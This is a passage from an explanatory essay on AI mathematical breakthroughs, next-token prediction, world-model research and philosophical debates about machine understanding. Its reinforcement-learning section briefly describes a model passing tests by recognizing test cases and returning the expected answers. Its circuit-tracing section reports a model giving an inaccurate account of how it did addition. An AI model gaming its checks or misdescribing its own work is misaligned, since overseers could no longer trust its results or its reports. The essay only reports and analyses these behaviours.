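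In October, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts from an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that the company gave the model roughly 4,000 problems, so most attempts led to no published result. OpenAI said that nearly every paper came from a single prompt to a single agent. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, told Scientific American that people should treat this claim as unverified until they can use the model themselves, according to Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*.

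Some of the manuscripts' results are proven, but others remain doubtful. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day because of a sign error, and revised 14 others. By late November, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026), about 42% of the main results had a Lean version. Sutherland expects most of the papers to be correct or fixable, but thinks some proofs contain errors, possibly serious ones. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at 30 papers in number theory, his own field. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that he found seven of them relevant, and that only one had been checked in Lean. Even a Lean version needs further tests, for example to confirm that it proves the right statement. Torres's *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in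 Lean* (2026) notes that by mid-November nobody had run these tests on many of OpenAI's results.

The best-verified and most surprising result is a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about where a certain function equals zero. The locations of these zeros determine how far the prime numbers can stray from their average spacing. Alpöge released the proof on 20 November 2026, having developed it with an internal version of Anthropic's model Claude. It consists of 17 million lines of Lean, with no paper for people to read. A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it as correct. Dozens of people had compiled the code, two independent tools had confirmed that it proved the standard statement of the hypothesis, and several separately written programs had checked the proof itself.

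Mathematicians can therefore be very confident that the Riemann hypothesis is true, although nobody can yet explain why. International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reported in early December that the Clay Institute had not decided whether to award its prize. The institute's president said the rules date from "a pre-AI era".

Alpöge and Buckmaster also released a stronger Navier–Stokes result on the same day. OpenAI's proof allows a smooth outside force to act on the fluid, while theirs needs no force. Their proof comes with a Lean version, but Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations* reported that nobody outside the team had checked it yet.

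### Is it only recombination?

A sceptic can accept these results and say that they merely recombine what mathematicians had already written down. There is good evidence of recombination. Tao (2026), in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, writes that the stronger Navier–Stokes proof follows one of the routes experts expected to work. The Riemann proof, on a first look, appears to draw on the full power of modern number theory and geometry. Alpöge calls its argument a descendant of one by Sergei Stepanov, who worked on a simpler version of the problem.

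But human mathematicians work this way too. Before this year, the only Millennium Prize Problem anyone had solved was the Poincaré conjecture. Grigori Perelman proved it in 2002 and 2003 by completing a programme that Richard Hamilton had begun about 20 years earlier. Nobody says that Perelman was confined to documented public information. In a March interview that Understanding AI quotes, Tao said that people prize the Riemann hypothesis partly because proving it would take either a new type of mathematics or a new connection between separate areas. By that standard, finding the right combination is a large part of the achievement in such a proof.

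One could also object that Alpöge, not Claude, did the combining. In his account, quoted in thezvi's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, he planned to combine two quite different ideas and steered Claude to the right setting for them, after which Claude "far outpaced" him. Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* adds that he admits he is not yet an expert in the parts Claude worked out. His employer has an obvious interest in this version of events, and the Lean check can't confirm who had which idea. Still, if the account is even roughly right, the proof is joint work that needed both contributors. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof is a better example of a system working largely by itself, although people chose the problem and launched the agents.

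A narrower version of the objection still holds. None of these results has yet been shown to contain a new concept on the scale of calculus or group theory, which changed what mathematicians could think about. That may be because nobody has fully understood the longest proofs yet, or because they contain no such concept. But very few mathematicians have ever produced one, so its absence would not show that AI falls short of skilled people.

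These successes don't show that AI can go beyond documented information in every field. A computer can check a proof or score a game of chess without any outside information, so a system can make millions of attempts and learn which ones work. But this kind of practice can't reveal that a particular oven runs hot at the back. To learn that, the system needs a temperature reading, a tray of rolls that burned in that oven, or a baker who tells it.

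## What can a system learn by predicting the next piece of text?

The third premise of the sceptical argument is that AI systems only predict patterns. This accurately describes pretraining, but predicting some texts well takes much more than knowing which words tend to follow which. Whether successful prediction would amount to understanding is a separate question.

### One step of training

Suppose the training text contains the sentence "She locked the door and put the key in her pocket." The model receives everything up to "her" and calculates a score z for every token in its vocabulary. A formula called softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one:

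p_i = e^(z_i) / Σ e^(z_j)

If the model gives "pocket" a probability p of 0.5, the penalty, called the loss, is −ln p, or 0.69. The loss would be only 0.11 for a probability of 0.9, and 4.61 for a probability of 0.01.

The training procedure then calculates how the loss would change if each weight were slightly larger, and moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss. The pressure to raise the correct token's score is proportional to 1 − p, which is 0.5 in this example and would be only 0.1 if the model had given "pocket" a probability of 0.9. A model therefore learns most from the tokens it predicted badly.

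The loss on a text is the sum of the losses on its tokens. If a model gives one token a probability of 0.5 and the next 0.9, it gives the pair a probability of 0.45. The loss on the pair is −ln 0.45, or 0.80, which equals the two tokens' losses added together. Minimizing the total loss is therefore the same as making the whole training text as probable as possible.

Giving one word a higher probability without a reason doesn't lower a model's average loss. If half of all such sentences end in "pocket" and half in "bag", a model that gives each word 0.5 has an average loss of 0.69. One that gives "pocket" 0.9 and "bag" 0.1 averages 1.20, because its loss is 2.30 whenever the word is "bag". To do better than 0.69, the model has to use something earlier in the text that separates the two cases. If the woman left her bag on a train three pages ago, 0.9 for "pocket" is a good prediction.

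### Why word frequencies are not enough

Reaching a low loss on arithmetic can require a model to learn how to add. A model could memorize the sums of all 8,100 pairs of two-digit numbers, but there are 8.1 billion pairs of five-digit numbers, and hardly any of them appear in the training text. A model that had learned only how often each number occurs would have to spread its probability over many thousands of possible answers to "48,213 + 27,964 =". If it spread the probability evenly over 100,000 answers, its loss would be 11.5, while a model that can add would have a loss close to zero.

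Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, popularized a harder example. A detective story ends with the detective gathering the suspects and announcing the murderer's name. With four equally likely suspects, a model that has learned nothing from the plot gives each a probability of 0.25, for a loss of 1.39. A model that has kept track of the alibis and the missing key might give the right name a probability of 0.9.

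In the detective story, a model can also beat 0.25 without following any clues if it has learned that crime writers rarely choose the most obvious suspect. The loss depends only on the probabilities a model gives, so a model that knows the genre can get the same loss as one that solved the case. A model may therefore learn a shallow method in training because it lowers the loss.

*Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) gives an extreme example of how well a shallow method can do. In its version of the game Connect 4, players drop discs into seven columns until the board is full, and a move is legal unless its column is full. If the columns are 1,000 discs high, a program that picks columns at random makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions, although it has no information about the board.

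### A game board recovered from lists of moves

To find out which method a network has learned, researchers have to look inside it or test it in unusual situations. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) looked inside Othello-GPT, a small language model trained only on lists of moves from Othello, a board game in which players trap and flip each other's discs. Each of the 60 playable squares was a token, and the model learned to predict the next move in 20 million random but legal games. The training data didn't include the rules or any description of the board.

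After training, Othello-GPT's top prediction was an illegal move only 0.01% of the time, down from 93% before training. Memorizing games could not have produced this result. Li and colleagues trained another network without any games that began with one particular opening move out of the four possible, which removed about a quarter of all games, and its predictions were still illegal only 0.02% of the time.

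Li and colleagues then tested whether the network kept track of the board. A network's activations are the numbers it calculates between input and output. The researchers trained a probe, a separate small network, to work out from these activations whether each square was empty, black or white. The best probe was wrong about 1.7% of the time. The same kind of probe was wrong about 26% of the time on an untrained Othello-GPT, so most of the information must have come from training.

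A probe can find information that the network itself never uses. To test whether Othello-GPT used its internal board to predict moves, Li and colleagues changed the activations in the middle of a calculation until the probe's output showed one disc in a different colour. The network's new predictions matched the legal moves on the altered board almost perfectly, with an average of 0.12 errors per position, compared with 2.68 if the predictions had stayed the same. The edits worked even for boards that could never arise in a legal game.

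Researchers call an internal representation of this kind a world model. Later work has strengthened the evidence for one in Othello. The original probes had to be fairly complex, because simple linear ones were wrong more than 20% of the time. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) found that linear probes work if they classify pieces as "mine" or "theirs" instead of black or white, which makes sense for a network that has to predict moves for both players. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025), Yuan and Søgaard repeated the experiment with seven language models of different designs and concluded that all had learned the layout of the board.

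Othello is very simple, though. Its board has 64 squares, its rules have no exceptions, and the list of moves completely determines the position. The experiment shows that predicting sequences can produce a model of what the sequences describe, but not how often this happens with messier material.

### Finding a way through Manhattan

Vafa and colleagues trained networks to predict the next turn in taxi journeys through Manhattan, a harder world than Othello because their map has about 4,600 intersections. They wrote each journey as an origin and a destination followed by a list of turns. One network learned from the shortest routes between pairs of places and another from random routes.

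Nearly all of both networks' top predictions were legal turns, and 97% of the routes from the shortest-route network really were the shortest. But both networks failed a test of consistency. When two journeys to the same destination have reached the same corner, the same onward routes must be open to both, and the test checked whether the networks' predictions reflected this. A network with a perfect map would score 1. The random-route network scored 0.50 and the shortest-route network 0.10.

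Vafa and colleagues also reconstructed a street map from the journeys generated by the network trained on random routes. The map had streets running in impossible directions and flyovers that don't exist. Occasional errors don't explain this, because the researchers got a much better map from journeys on the true map with artificial errors added at the same rate.

They then added detours by sometimes replacing the network's chosen turn with a random legal one. The table gives the share of journeys that were still valid.

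| Network trained on | No detours | 1% chance per turn | 10% chance per turn | 75% chance per turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest routes | 99% | 69% | 8% | 0% |
| Random routes | 99% | 99% | 100% | 74% |

Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, looked inside the random-route network and found an accurate street map, although Vafa and colleagues had concluded that even this network was very far from having learned one. At 99.6% of intersections, they could correctly identify the taxi's location from the network's activations at least 90% of the time. When they edited the activations to represent the taxi at a different corner next to its destination, the network chose the correct turn for the new corner in 93% of test cases, compared with none without the edit. They also found a "goal compass", a pattern of activity that represents the direction of the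 destination.

According to Beckmann and colleagues, a network with a good map still makes illegal turns because it loses track of its position. It represents each intersection as a direction in a space with far fewer dimensions than there are intersections, so the directions overlap, and activating one partly activates others. On long journeys of a kind that was rare in training, the signal for the true position weakens, and the signal for a wrong intersection can exceed it. This is often harmless, because intersections with similar directions tend to allow the same turns. When Beckmann and colleagues artificially strengthened the correct signal, the share of journeys without an illegal turn rose from 91.5% to 97.3%.

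They also re-examined the consistency test. In all 146 pairs of journeys they inspected, the network had correctly placed both taxis at the same corner, yet 94 of the pairs failed the test because the network made errors later, on the difficult onward routes. This is a convincing reply for the random-route network, although a network with an accurate map can still make mistakes when using it on difficult routes.

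Even after the reply, the shortest-route network's map still seems poor, because Beckmann and colleagues could reliably identify only 12.7% of intersections from its activations. Training only on efficient journeys does little to teach a network what happens after a wrong turn. Networks trained on Othello show the same pattern. When Vafa and colleagues forced unexpected moves, the network trained on random games kept playing legally almost every time, while the one trained on championship games failed immediately.

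Human writing probably falls between these cases. People mostly write sensible things, just as experts mostly play good moves, but they write about a very wide range of situations, including mistakes.

### Orbits without gravity

Johannes Kepler described the planets' paths as ellipses in the early 17th century, and his description predicted their positions very well. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses with a law of gravity that also applies to tides and falling apples. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked whether a network that learns to predict orbits also learns Newton's law by itself.

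Researchers trained a network on ten million simulated sequences of planetary positions. Its predictions for new solar systems explained more than 99.99% of the variation in position. They then gave it some further training to output the gravitational force on each planet, which follows directly from the masses and the distance. This should have been easy if the network had already been using Newton's law.

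The model's force predictions were poor. Vafa and colleagues used a formula-searching program to look for the law behind them, and it returned a different formula for each sample of solar systems. Newton's law makes the force proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the two masses and r is the distance between them. One of the formulas the program returned was cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which doesn't include the distance.

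This is a striking failure, but the training did not require the network to do better. Someone who knows the ellipse can continue the orbit without thinking about forces, so fitting an ellipse and applying Newton's law give the same low loss. The difference matters only in tasks the network had never had to do.

*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) traces part of the problem to how the network received its data. Vafa and colleagues had cut each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated every bin as a separate token. Before training, neighbouring bins were as unrelated to the network as two random words, and even after training it had learned only roughly which positions were close together. The network needs to judge distances to calculate a force that depends on them.

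Liu and colleagues gave their network plain numbers instead of bins and added noise to its training data so that small errors would not build up. It then learned to fit ellipses, as Kepler did. When they also restricted it to the most recent positions, it no longer had enough of the orbit to fit an ellipse, and its activations began to represent Newtonian forces. The restriction is natural in physics, where a planet's next position depends on its current position and velocity, but Liu and colleagues had the advantage of knowing this in advance.

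Vafa and colleagues found a milder version of the same shortfall in Othello. They retrained networks to output the full board. Even when the predicted board was wrong, it often had exactly the same legal moves as the real one. The networks had recovered just enough of the position to predict the legal next moves, which is all their original training rewarded.

### Planning a rhyme and adding two numbers

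Othello-GPT and the taxi networks are far simpler than a commercial language model and much easier to examine. In March 2025, researchers at Anthropic published the most detailed attempt up to that time to examine a commercial model, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025). They studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from 2024, with a method called circuit tracing. They built an approximate copy of the model whose parts, called features, often correspond to recognizable concepts such as "Texas" or "rhymes with *it*". They traced how the features influenced one another on a particular input, then tested the result by suppressing or activating features in the real model.

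For example, the model correctly completed a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas with "Austin". Tracing showed that it worked out the answer rather than only recalling a stock phrase. Features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to produce "Austin". When Lindsey and colleagues replaced the Texas features with California ones, the model answered "Sacramento". There was also some evidence of a direct shortcut from Dallas to Austin, so the model was using both methods at once.

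They also had the model complete a rhyming couplet that began "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". Although a language model produces one token at a time, features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model had begun the second line. The finished line ended in "rabbit". Changing these features at the line break changed the last word of the poem, but the same change elsewhere had no effect.

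A comment on *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*, Anthropic's blog post about the research, gives a simple reason why training on the next token can produce planning. To choose correctly between "a" and "an", a model needs some idea of the word that will follow, such as "astronomer". Planning helps in the same way over a whole line of a poem, because the middle words are easier to predict for a model that has worked out how the line will end.

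The model used a less familiar method to add 36 and 59. One path estimated the size of the answer while another, in parallel, worked out the last digit from the fact that 6 and 9 make a number ending in 5. Together they gave 95. When Lindsey and colleagues asked the model how it had got the answer, it described the method taught in schools of adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens.

That account was wrong, but the training explains why the model gave it. Many people online explain how to carry the 1, and a model that learns to predict their explanations will produce similar ones. It learned its way of adding separately, by being trained to get sums right, and nothing in pretraining rewards it for making its explanation match its method. A model's description of its own method is therefore poor evidence of that method, though people also often give tidy explanations of judgements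 they reached in some other way.

Lindsey and colleagues report that their method gave them satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that they chose successful examples to publish. They found features for planned words in only about half of the poems. The cases show that a language model can reason in steps and plan ahead, but not how often it does so.

### The marks that prediction leaves

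If prediction shapes a model's methods, it should also affect the model's mistakes. In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) looked for this effect in tasks where probability ought to be irrelevant. Autoregression means predicting each item in a sequence from the ones before it.

One of their tasks was to decode a cipher that replaces each letter with the one 13 places further along the alphabet. Decoding is mechanical, so a message such as "the cat sat down" should be no easier than the same words in a random order. But GPT-4 decoded 51% of messages correctly when the answer was a probable sentence and only 13% when it was an improbable one. It also did worse with unusual versions of a task. When the shift was 12 places, which is much rarer on the internet than 13, GPT-4 decoded "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning" as "Wait, we are not prepared for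 the apocalypse yet."

The mistake is fluent English, as one would expect from a system trained on ordinary text. When a model is unsure of a letter, choosing the one that makes a familiar word usually lowers its loss. People read bad handwriting the same way, which works well unless the writer meant something strange.

Arithmetic showed the same effect. GPT-4 correctly multiplied 328 by 9/5 and added 32, the formula for converting Celsius to Fahrenheit. When asked to multiply the same number by 7/5 and add 31, it answered 457.6 instead of 490.2. A system that had simply learned to multiply and add would do about equally well on both calculations.

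GPT-4 had little training in reasoning at length, so McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) repeated some of the tests on the reasoning model o1 in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*. This model did much better than GPT-4, especially on rare versions of tasks. For example, it formed acronyms from the second letters of words almost as reliably as from the first. But its accuracy on the cipher task still ranged from 47% for the least probable answers to 92% for the most probable. It also used more tokens on improbable answers, which suggests they were harder for it.

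*Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks* (2025) tested DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from the same year, on a similar cipher. The model correctly decoded a text whose solution was a string of nonsense words, but its written reasoning contained repeated doubts about the result because it "does not make sense in English". When the model had to encode a text, its reasoning steps were correct but its final answer was wrong.

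These models are old, and the effect may be much smaller in their successors. McCoy and colleagues also suggested an easy remedy for ciphers. A model that can run code can write a short program that shifts every letter exactly, and the program works equally well on nonsense. The remedy is harder to apply where no simple program exists. For example, a doctor's notes may describe symptoms that look like a common illness but point to a rare one, so the correct diagnosis is also an improbable answer.

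### From matching text to succeeding at tasks

In 2023, McCoy and colleagues set aside the later stages of training, reasoning that pretraining took up most of the process and probably mattered most. That was reasonable at the time, but developers now use far more reinforcement learning. In July 2025, Elon Musk's company xAI said it had run reinforcement learning for its model Grok 4 on the same scale as pretraining.

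Reinforcement learning maximizes an average reward instead of minimizing −ln p. If y is the model's attempt at a task x, and R is the reward that a check gives it, the objective is

J = E[R(x, y)]

Suppose a model attempts a mathematics problem ten times and gets the right answer twice. A right answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one 0, so the average reward is 0.2. A common version of the method weights each attempt by its reward minus the average, so the two successes get +0.8 each and the eight failures get −0.2 each. The method then adjusts the model to make every token in the successful attempts more probable and every token in the failures less probable.

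Pretraining and reinforcement learning both change the probabilities of tokens, but by different standards. Pretraining penalizes an original proof if the mathematician who wrote the training text proved the result another way, and it rewards reproducing a popular misconception whenever the text contains one. Reinforcement learning with a reliable check on the answer rewards the original proof if it is correct and penalizes the misconception. *A Tutorial on LLM Reasoning* (2025) suggests that this shift from minimizing prediction errors to maximizing reward was probably one of the main techniques behind o1.

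Reinforcement learning also depends on pretraining to produce a model that succeeds at least occasionally. If all ten attempts fail, every reward equals the average, so every weight is zero and the model learns nothing. This dependence is presumably why traces of prediction remained in o1. McCoy and colleagues sensibly conclude that a full account of a model has to consider everything its developers optimized it for.

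Reinforcement learning also doesn't guarantee that a model learns the intended skill, because the training depends only on the score. A program can pass its tests by recognizing the test cases and returning the expected answers, and if nobody checks for this, the training will reward it. Pretraining has the same weakness, since a model predicting the murderer's name in a detective novel can get the same loss by solving the murder or by knowing the habits of crime writers.

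"It only predicts text" is therefore a good description of a current model's output, which is still a probability for each possible next token, but it leaves out a large part of how the model was trained. For example, Othello-GPT and AlphaZero can both take a game in progress and output a probability for every possible move. But AlphaZero learned from whether it won, while Othello-GPT learned to predict which moves might come next in random games and so has no tendency to play well.

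## Does successful prediction amount to understanding?

A network trained on prediction can end up with a usable map of Manhattan or an accurate record of an Othello board. Some people would call that a simple form of understanding, while others think no amount of prediction could produce understanding. The two groups often agree about what the network does but mean different things by "understanding".

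### Three senses of the word

A cook may understand why pasta takes longer to cook on a mountain, where lower air pressure makes water boil at a lower temperature. She probably had a conscious experience of grasping this explanation when she first heard it. Her words are also connected to the world, which researchers call grounding, because she has watched water boil and knows what heat feels like. And she can use the explanation to infer, without being told, that potatoes will take longer too or that a pressure cooker would help. This ability to explain, draw inferences and transfer knowledge to new cases is functional understanding.

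In people, the three usually go together, but not always. In 2002, the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil found that people thought they understood zips and flush toilets fairly well, but rated their understanding lower after having to write down how these work. They had felt they understood without having much of the ability.

Capability requires functional understanding by definition, because functional understanding is the ability to handle new cases. Grounding matters more for some tasks than for others. A system can explain boiling without any contact with water, but it needs a camera or a thermometer to tell that a particular pan is about to boil over. Conscious understanding matters to capability only if the abilities require conscious experience.

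### The Chinese room

In 1980 the philosopher John Searle imagined himself locked in a room with boxes of Chinese symbols and a rule book in English. People outside pass in questions written in Chinese. Searle matches the symbols by their shapes, follows the rules and passes out answers that a native speaker might have written, all without understanding any Chinese. A computer also manipulates symbols by formal rules, so in Searle's view running a program cannot be enough for understanding.

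The best-known reply is that Searle is only one part of a system, and that the whole system, including the rule book and his notes, might understand Chinese even though he doesn't. Searle answered that he could memorize the rule book and do all the work in his head. The system would then contain nothing but him, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese. Defenders of the reply say his brain would then be running two systems, and that the English-speaking one has no access to what the other understands.

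The neurobiologist Gilestro adds in *The Mimicry Trap* that no single neuron or region of the brain understands language either, though people do. Gilestro illustrates this with patients whose surgeons had cut the connection between the two halves of the brain. When researchers showed the word "walk" only to the right half, the patient got up and walked. The left half, which controls speech but had not seen the word, made up a reason for walking, such as wanting a drink. The right half apparently understood the word by itself, which fits poorly with the claim that no region understands language. But the example does show that the part of a system that speaks may know nothing of what another part understands, which is what the reply claims about Searle.

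This shows that Searle can't conclude that the room doesn't understand Chinese just because he doesn't, but it doesn't prove that the room does. The dispute hardly matters to the question of capability, though. Searle assumes from the start that the room's answers are perfect, so his argument can't show that performance has a limit.

### An octopus on the line

In 2020, the computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller used a thought experiment to predict a failure. Two English speakers live on separate desert islands and send each other messages through an undersea cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It has never seen the islands, but it is good at statistics and learns to predict how one speaker replies to the other. Then it cuts the cable and takes that speaker's place.

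The octopus manages small talk, and when the remaining islander describes a coconut catapult she has built, it can congratulate her. But when a bear attacks her and she asks how to defend herself with some sticks, the octopus can't help because it doesn't know what bears or sticks are. Bender and Koller define meaning as the relation between words and what a speaker intends to convey, which usually concerns something outside language. Text contains only the words, so Bender and Koller conclude that a system trained on text alone cannot learn what the words mean.

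Today's models do give sensible advice about bears and sticks. The octopus had only two people's messages to learn from, while a model is trained on countless descriptions of bears, sticks and fights. Bender and Koller could reply that the model's advice is second-hand, taken from the experience of the people who wrote those descriptions. That is true, but almost everyone's knowledge of the inside of the sun is second-hand too. Developers also now train models on images, so the models no longer learn from text alone.

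Models still have some trouble with grounding. In the discussion under Leiter Reports' *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?* (2026), one commenter describes a test by the statistician Gary Smith, who asked models for a picture of a possum with its body parts labelled. They drew the animal well but placed the labels almost at random, with "ear" pointing to a foot, for example. The commenter blames a lack of experience with real animals. Another blames the way developers built the models, training the vision components separately and attaching them to a finished language model. If that is right, better training should fix the problem without giving the model a body. The top models' low error rates on Humanity's First Exam, which has many prompts with pictures, fit the second explanation better, although the exam tests reading pictures, not drawing them.

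Law professors have found that AI models decide cases more like law students than like judges. The suggested reason is that models learn from written decisions, which leave out some of what influenced the judge. More written decisions or camera footage won't help, but a record of how judges vote when the written law is the same might.

### Stochastic parrots

In 2021 Bender, Timnit Gebru and two colleagues described language models as "stochastic parrots", systems that string words together according to how words usually combine, without reference to meaning. Much of their paper was about other problems, such as the energy that training uses, prejudice in the training data and the risk that fluent text will mislead people. People now use the phrase outside that context, as shorthand for several arguments.

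*Hunting Undead Stochastic Parrots*, a post on the forum LessWrong, finds three claims in the original "stochastic parrots" paper: that models lack the right kind of internal process, that adjusting weights cannot produce genuine understanding, and that using language requires a social role in which one is accountable for what one says. A commenter on the post defends a weaker reading, that models fresh from pretraining only predict how likely each token is, but concedes that this no longer applies to models that have had further training.

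The objection most relevant to capability is that models reproduce associations and must therefore fail on new problems. *What Kind of Reasoning (if any) is an LLM actually doing?* (2025) gives the example of a model that is given "smoke" and outputs "fire" because the two words often occur together as cause and effect. A model with only this association would also predict a fire when the smoke comes from a machine at a rock concert, while one that had learned something about causes would not.

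The computer scientists Sanjeev Arora and Anirudh Goyal offer one reply. Quanta Magazine (2024) describes their theory that larger models learn to combine skills in ways that probably never occurred in the training text. This is plausible because 1,000 language skills, such as using a metaphor or drawing a statistical inference, form more than 41 billion sets of four, too many for any body of text to contain good examples of them all. Arora's team tested some of the theory's predictions, and the models behaved almost exactly as expected.

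A model is also too small to be a list of stored answers. Gilestro estimates that Llama 3.1 70B takes up about 140 gigabytes but learned from 4 to 15 terabytes of text, 30 to 100 times as much. It could still have memorized some passages. Compression alone doesn't prove understanding, since a zip program compresses files without understanding them.

Philosophers often express the same doubt by saying that models can only interpolate between known examples, not extrapolate beyond them. One commenter on Leiter Reports agrees but adds that most human work, including most science, is also interpolation. Another replies that the distinction is hard to apply to large networks. If you measured a hundred people on a thousand unrelated traits, the next person would almost certainly fall outside the range on at least one trait. Similarly, nearly every new input to a network differs from all its training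 data in some respect. The claim that models only interpolate is therefore false if taken literally, and critics who mean something else need to explain what they mean.

### The case that human-level intelligence is already here

Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) argue in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, a comment in *Nature*, that successful prediction does amount to understanding. Two of the four are philosophers, and the others work on machine learning and linguistics. Their argument is an inference to the best explanation, which means accepting the hypothesis that would best explain the evidence. We talk to a colleague, watch her solve problems and conclude that she understands, without looking inside her head, because nothing else explains her behaviour as well. Chen and colleagues want to apply the same standard to machines.

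They take general intelligence to be a sufficient breadth and depth of cognitive abilities. No sharp line marks what is sufficient, but there are clear cases on either side, such as people and pocket calculators. Johnson, writing for their university, describes three tiers of increasingly demanding evidence:

- The Turing-test tier requires basic literacy and adequate conversation. In a 2025 study, judges took GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time, much more often than they picked the actual people.
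- The expert tier requires gold-medal results in academic olympiads, doctoral-level problem solving in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning.
- The superhuman tier requires revolutionary scientific breakthroughs, which very few people ever make.

Chen and colleagues argued in February that the leading models had reached the expert tier. This autumn's Riemann hypothesis and Navier–Stokes proofs arguably belong to the superhuman tier, though only in mathematics.

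One reply to the objection that models are merely parrots is that they now solve new problems, including unpublished mathematics. Another objection is that models have no world model. The reply is that having one requires only the ability to predict what would happen if things were different, as when a model expects a dropped glass to shatter but not a dropped pillow. This standard is purely functional, and a commenter under Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* observes that it conflicts with Searle's argument, which the reply doesn't address. It is still reasonable as a claim about capability, and evidence from inside networks supports it for simple worlds such as Othello.

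Chen and colleagues argue that intelligence does not require a body. They say we would call an alien intelligent even if it only talked to us by radio, and that Stephen Hawking's paralysis did not make him any less intelligent. In the comments on Daily Nous, Will Conner replied that embodiment matters because an intelligent creature has to respond to feedback from its surroundings, and Hawking's body gave him such feedback all his life. Daniel Story pointed out that Chen and colleagues change their definition. They first say that a general intelligence can do almost all the cognitive tasks a person can, but later exclude tasks that involve controlling a body.

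Story's criticism seems fair, but it affects only the scope of the conclusion. Hawking is a good example if the claim is restricted to tasks without physical movement. Even then, Chen and colleagues argue only that models match individual people, and explicitly don't require a system to exceed them. They also treat agency as separate from intelligence.

### Like outputs from unlike processes

Walter Quattrociocchi, Valerio Capraro and Marcus reply that very different processes can produce similar behaviour. They cite a 1964 experiment in which psychologists trained pigeons to tell photographs with people in them from photographs without. The pigeons then did the same with photographs they had never seen, but nobody concludes from this that a pigeon has an abstract concept of a person and can reason about it.

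However, the pigeons could recognize people in new photographs. They couldn't use the distinction for anything else, as further tests would show. The example is therefore a good warning against inferring a lot from a single skill, but Chen and colleagues' argument depends on a very wide range of skills.

The other example is a study in which people and language models judged the reliability of news sources. According to Marcus and his co-authors, the models often reached the same verdicts as people but used different criteria. When the evidence was thin or mixed, people tended to lower their confidence or withhold judgement, while the models gave confident verdicts even if the uncertainty was noted in the material. Quattrociocchi and colleagues call this replacement of judgement by plausibility "epistemia".

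Gilestro draws almost the opposite conclusion from the same study. He points out that six models agreed with expert ratings 85% to 97% of the time, while the human participants, who were not experts, did no better than chance. He finds it strange to call the models' better performance an illusion and treat the people's worse performance as an alternative method. He is right that the models' ratings were more accurate. But a model that rates familiar outlets correctly because its training data described their reputations may do badly with a new outlet, and its confidence would not reveal the problem. Testing it on new outlets would show whether this happens.

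*AI and the human mind* (Vannacci, 2026), another letter to *Nature*, objects to treating both people and language models as black boxes, arguing that only the human mind is one. Vannacci argues that we can only explain human behaviour by intelligence because we don't know how brains produce thought, whereas we know that language models work by statistical optimization of token prediction, which explains their behaviour without reference to understanding. On this view, establishing AGI would require showing behaviour that the known mechanism can't fully explain.

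By this standard, no machine that people build could qualify, because its mechanism would always account for its behaviour. But if neuroscientists one day explained the brain completely, we would hardly conclude that nobody had ever understood anything. Besides, "optimization of token prediction" describes how developers train a model, not how the trained model gets its answers. Training explains why a model adds 36 and 59 correctly, but researchers had to investigate separately to discover that the model uses two parallel paths.

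The philosopher Edward Feser has compared AI to stage magic. A trick can become more convincing without ever becoming real magic, and in his view a simulation of thought likewise never becomes thought. Whether the comparison is a good one depends on what is being simulated. Searle often pointed out that a simulated storm doesn't get anyone wet, but a simulated calculation gives the same answer as a real one. Legal reasoning seems more like the calculation, at least for a client who needs a contract.

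In *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought*, Salvaggio (2026) comes close to accepting that successful prediction amounts to understanding in programming. Because code either runs or doesn't, a machine that behaves as if it can code is hard to distinguish from one that can. But he would say only that a model which passes the bar exam behaves as if it knows the law, rather than that it does. He asks how a model could behave as if it had felt a police baton in its back, which is a fair question about experience. He also objects that developers build these systems to pass the tests people use to judge them, which is a good reason to use new tests but not to disregard tests altogether.

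### What the mechanism is evidence of

Tim Maudlin, a philosopher of physics, makes a better argument from mechanism in the discussion on Daily Nous. He argues that an inference to the best explanation has to use all the relevant information, including how the thing came about. A glance at a piece of fruit in a grocery store is normally enough to tell that it grew on a plant, but it wouldn't be if you knew that many people had worked hard to make convincing imitations.

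Bayes' rule shows how this works. A piece of evidence multiplies the odds of a hypothesis by

P(evidence | hypothesis) / P(evidence | not hypothesis)

Suppose that 90% of students who understand a subject pass the exam, as do 5% of those who don't. A pass then multiplies the odds that a student understands the subject by 18. A model may have seen thousands of similar questions, so it might have a 60% chance of passing without understanding, in which case a pass multiplies the odds by only 1.5. On questions unlike anything in the training data, that chance would be lower, and a pass would be stronger evidence of understanding.

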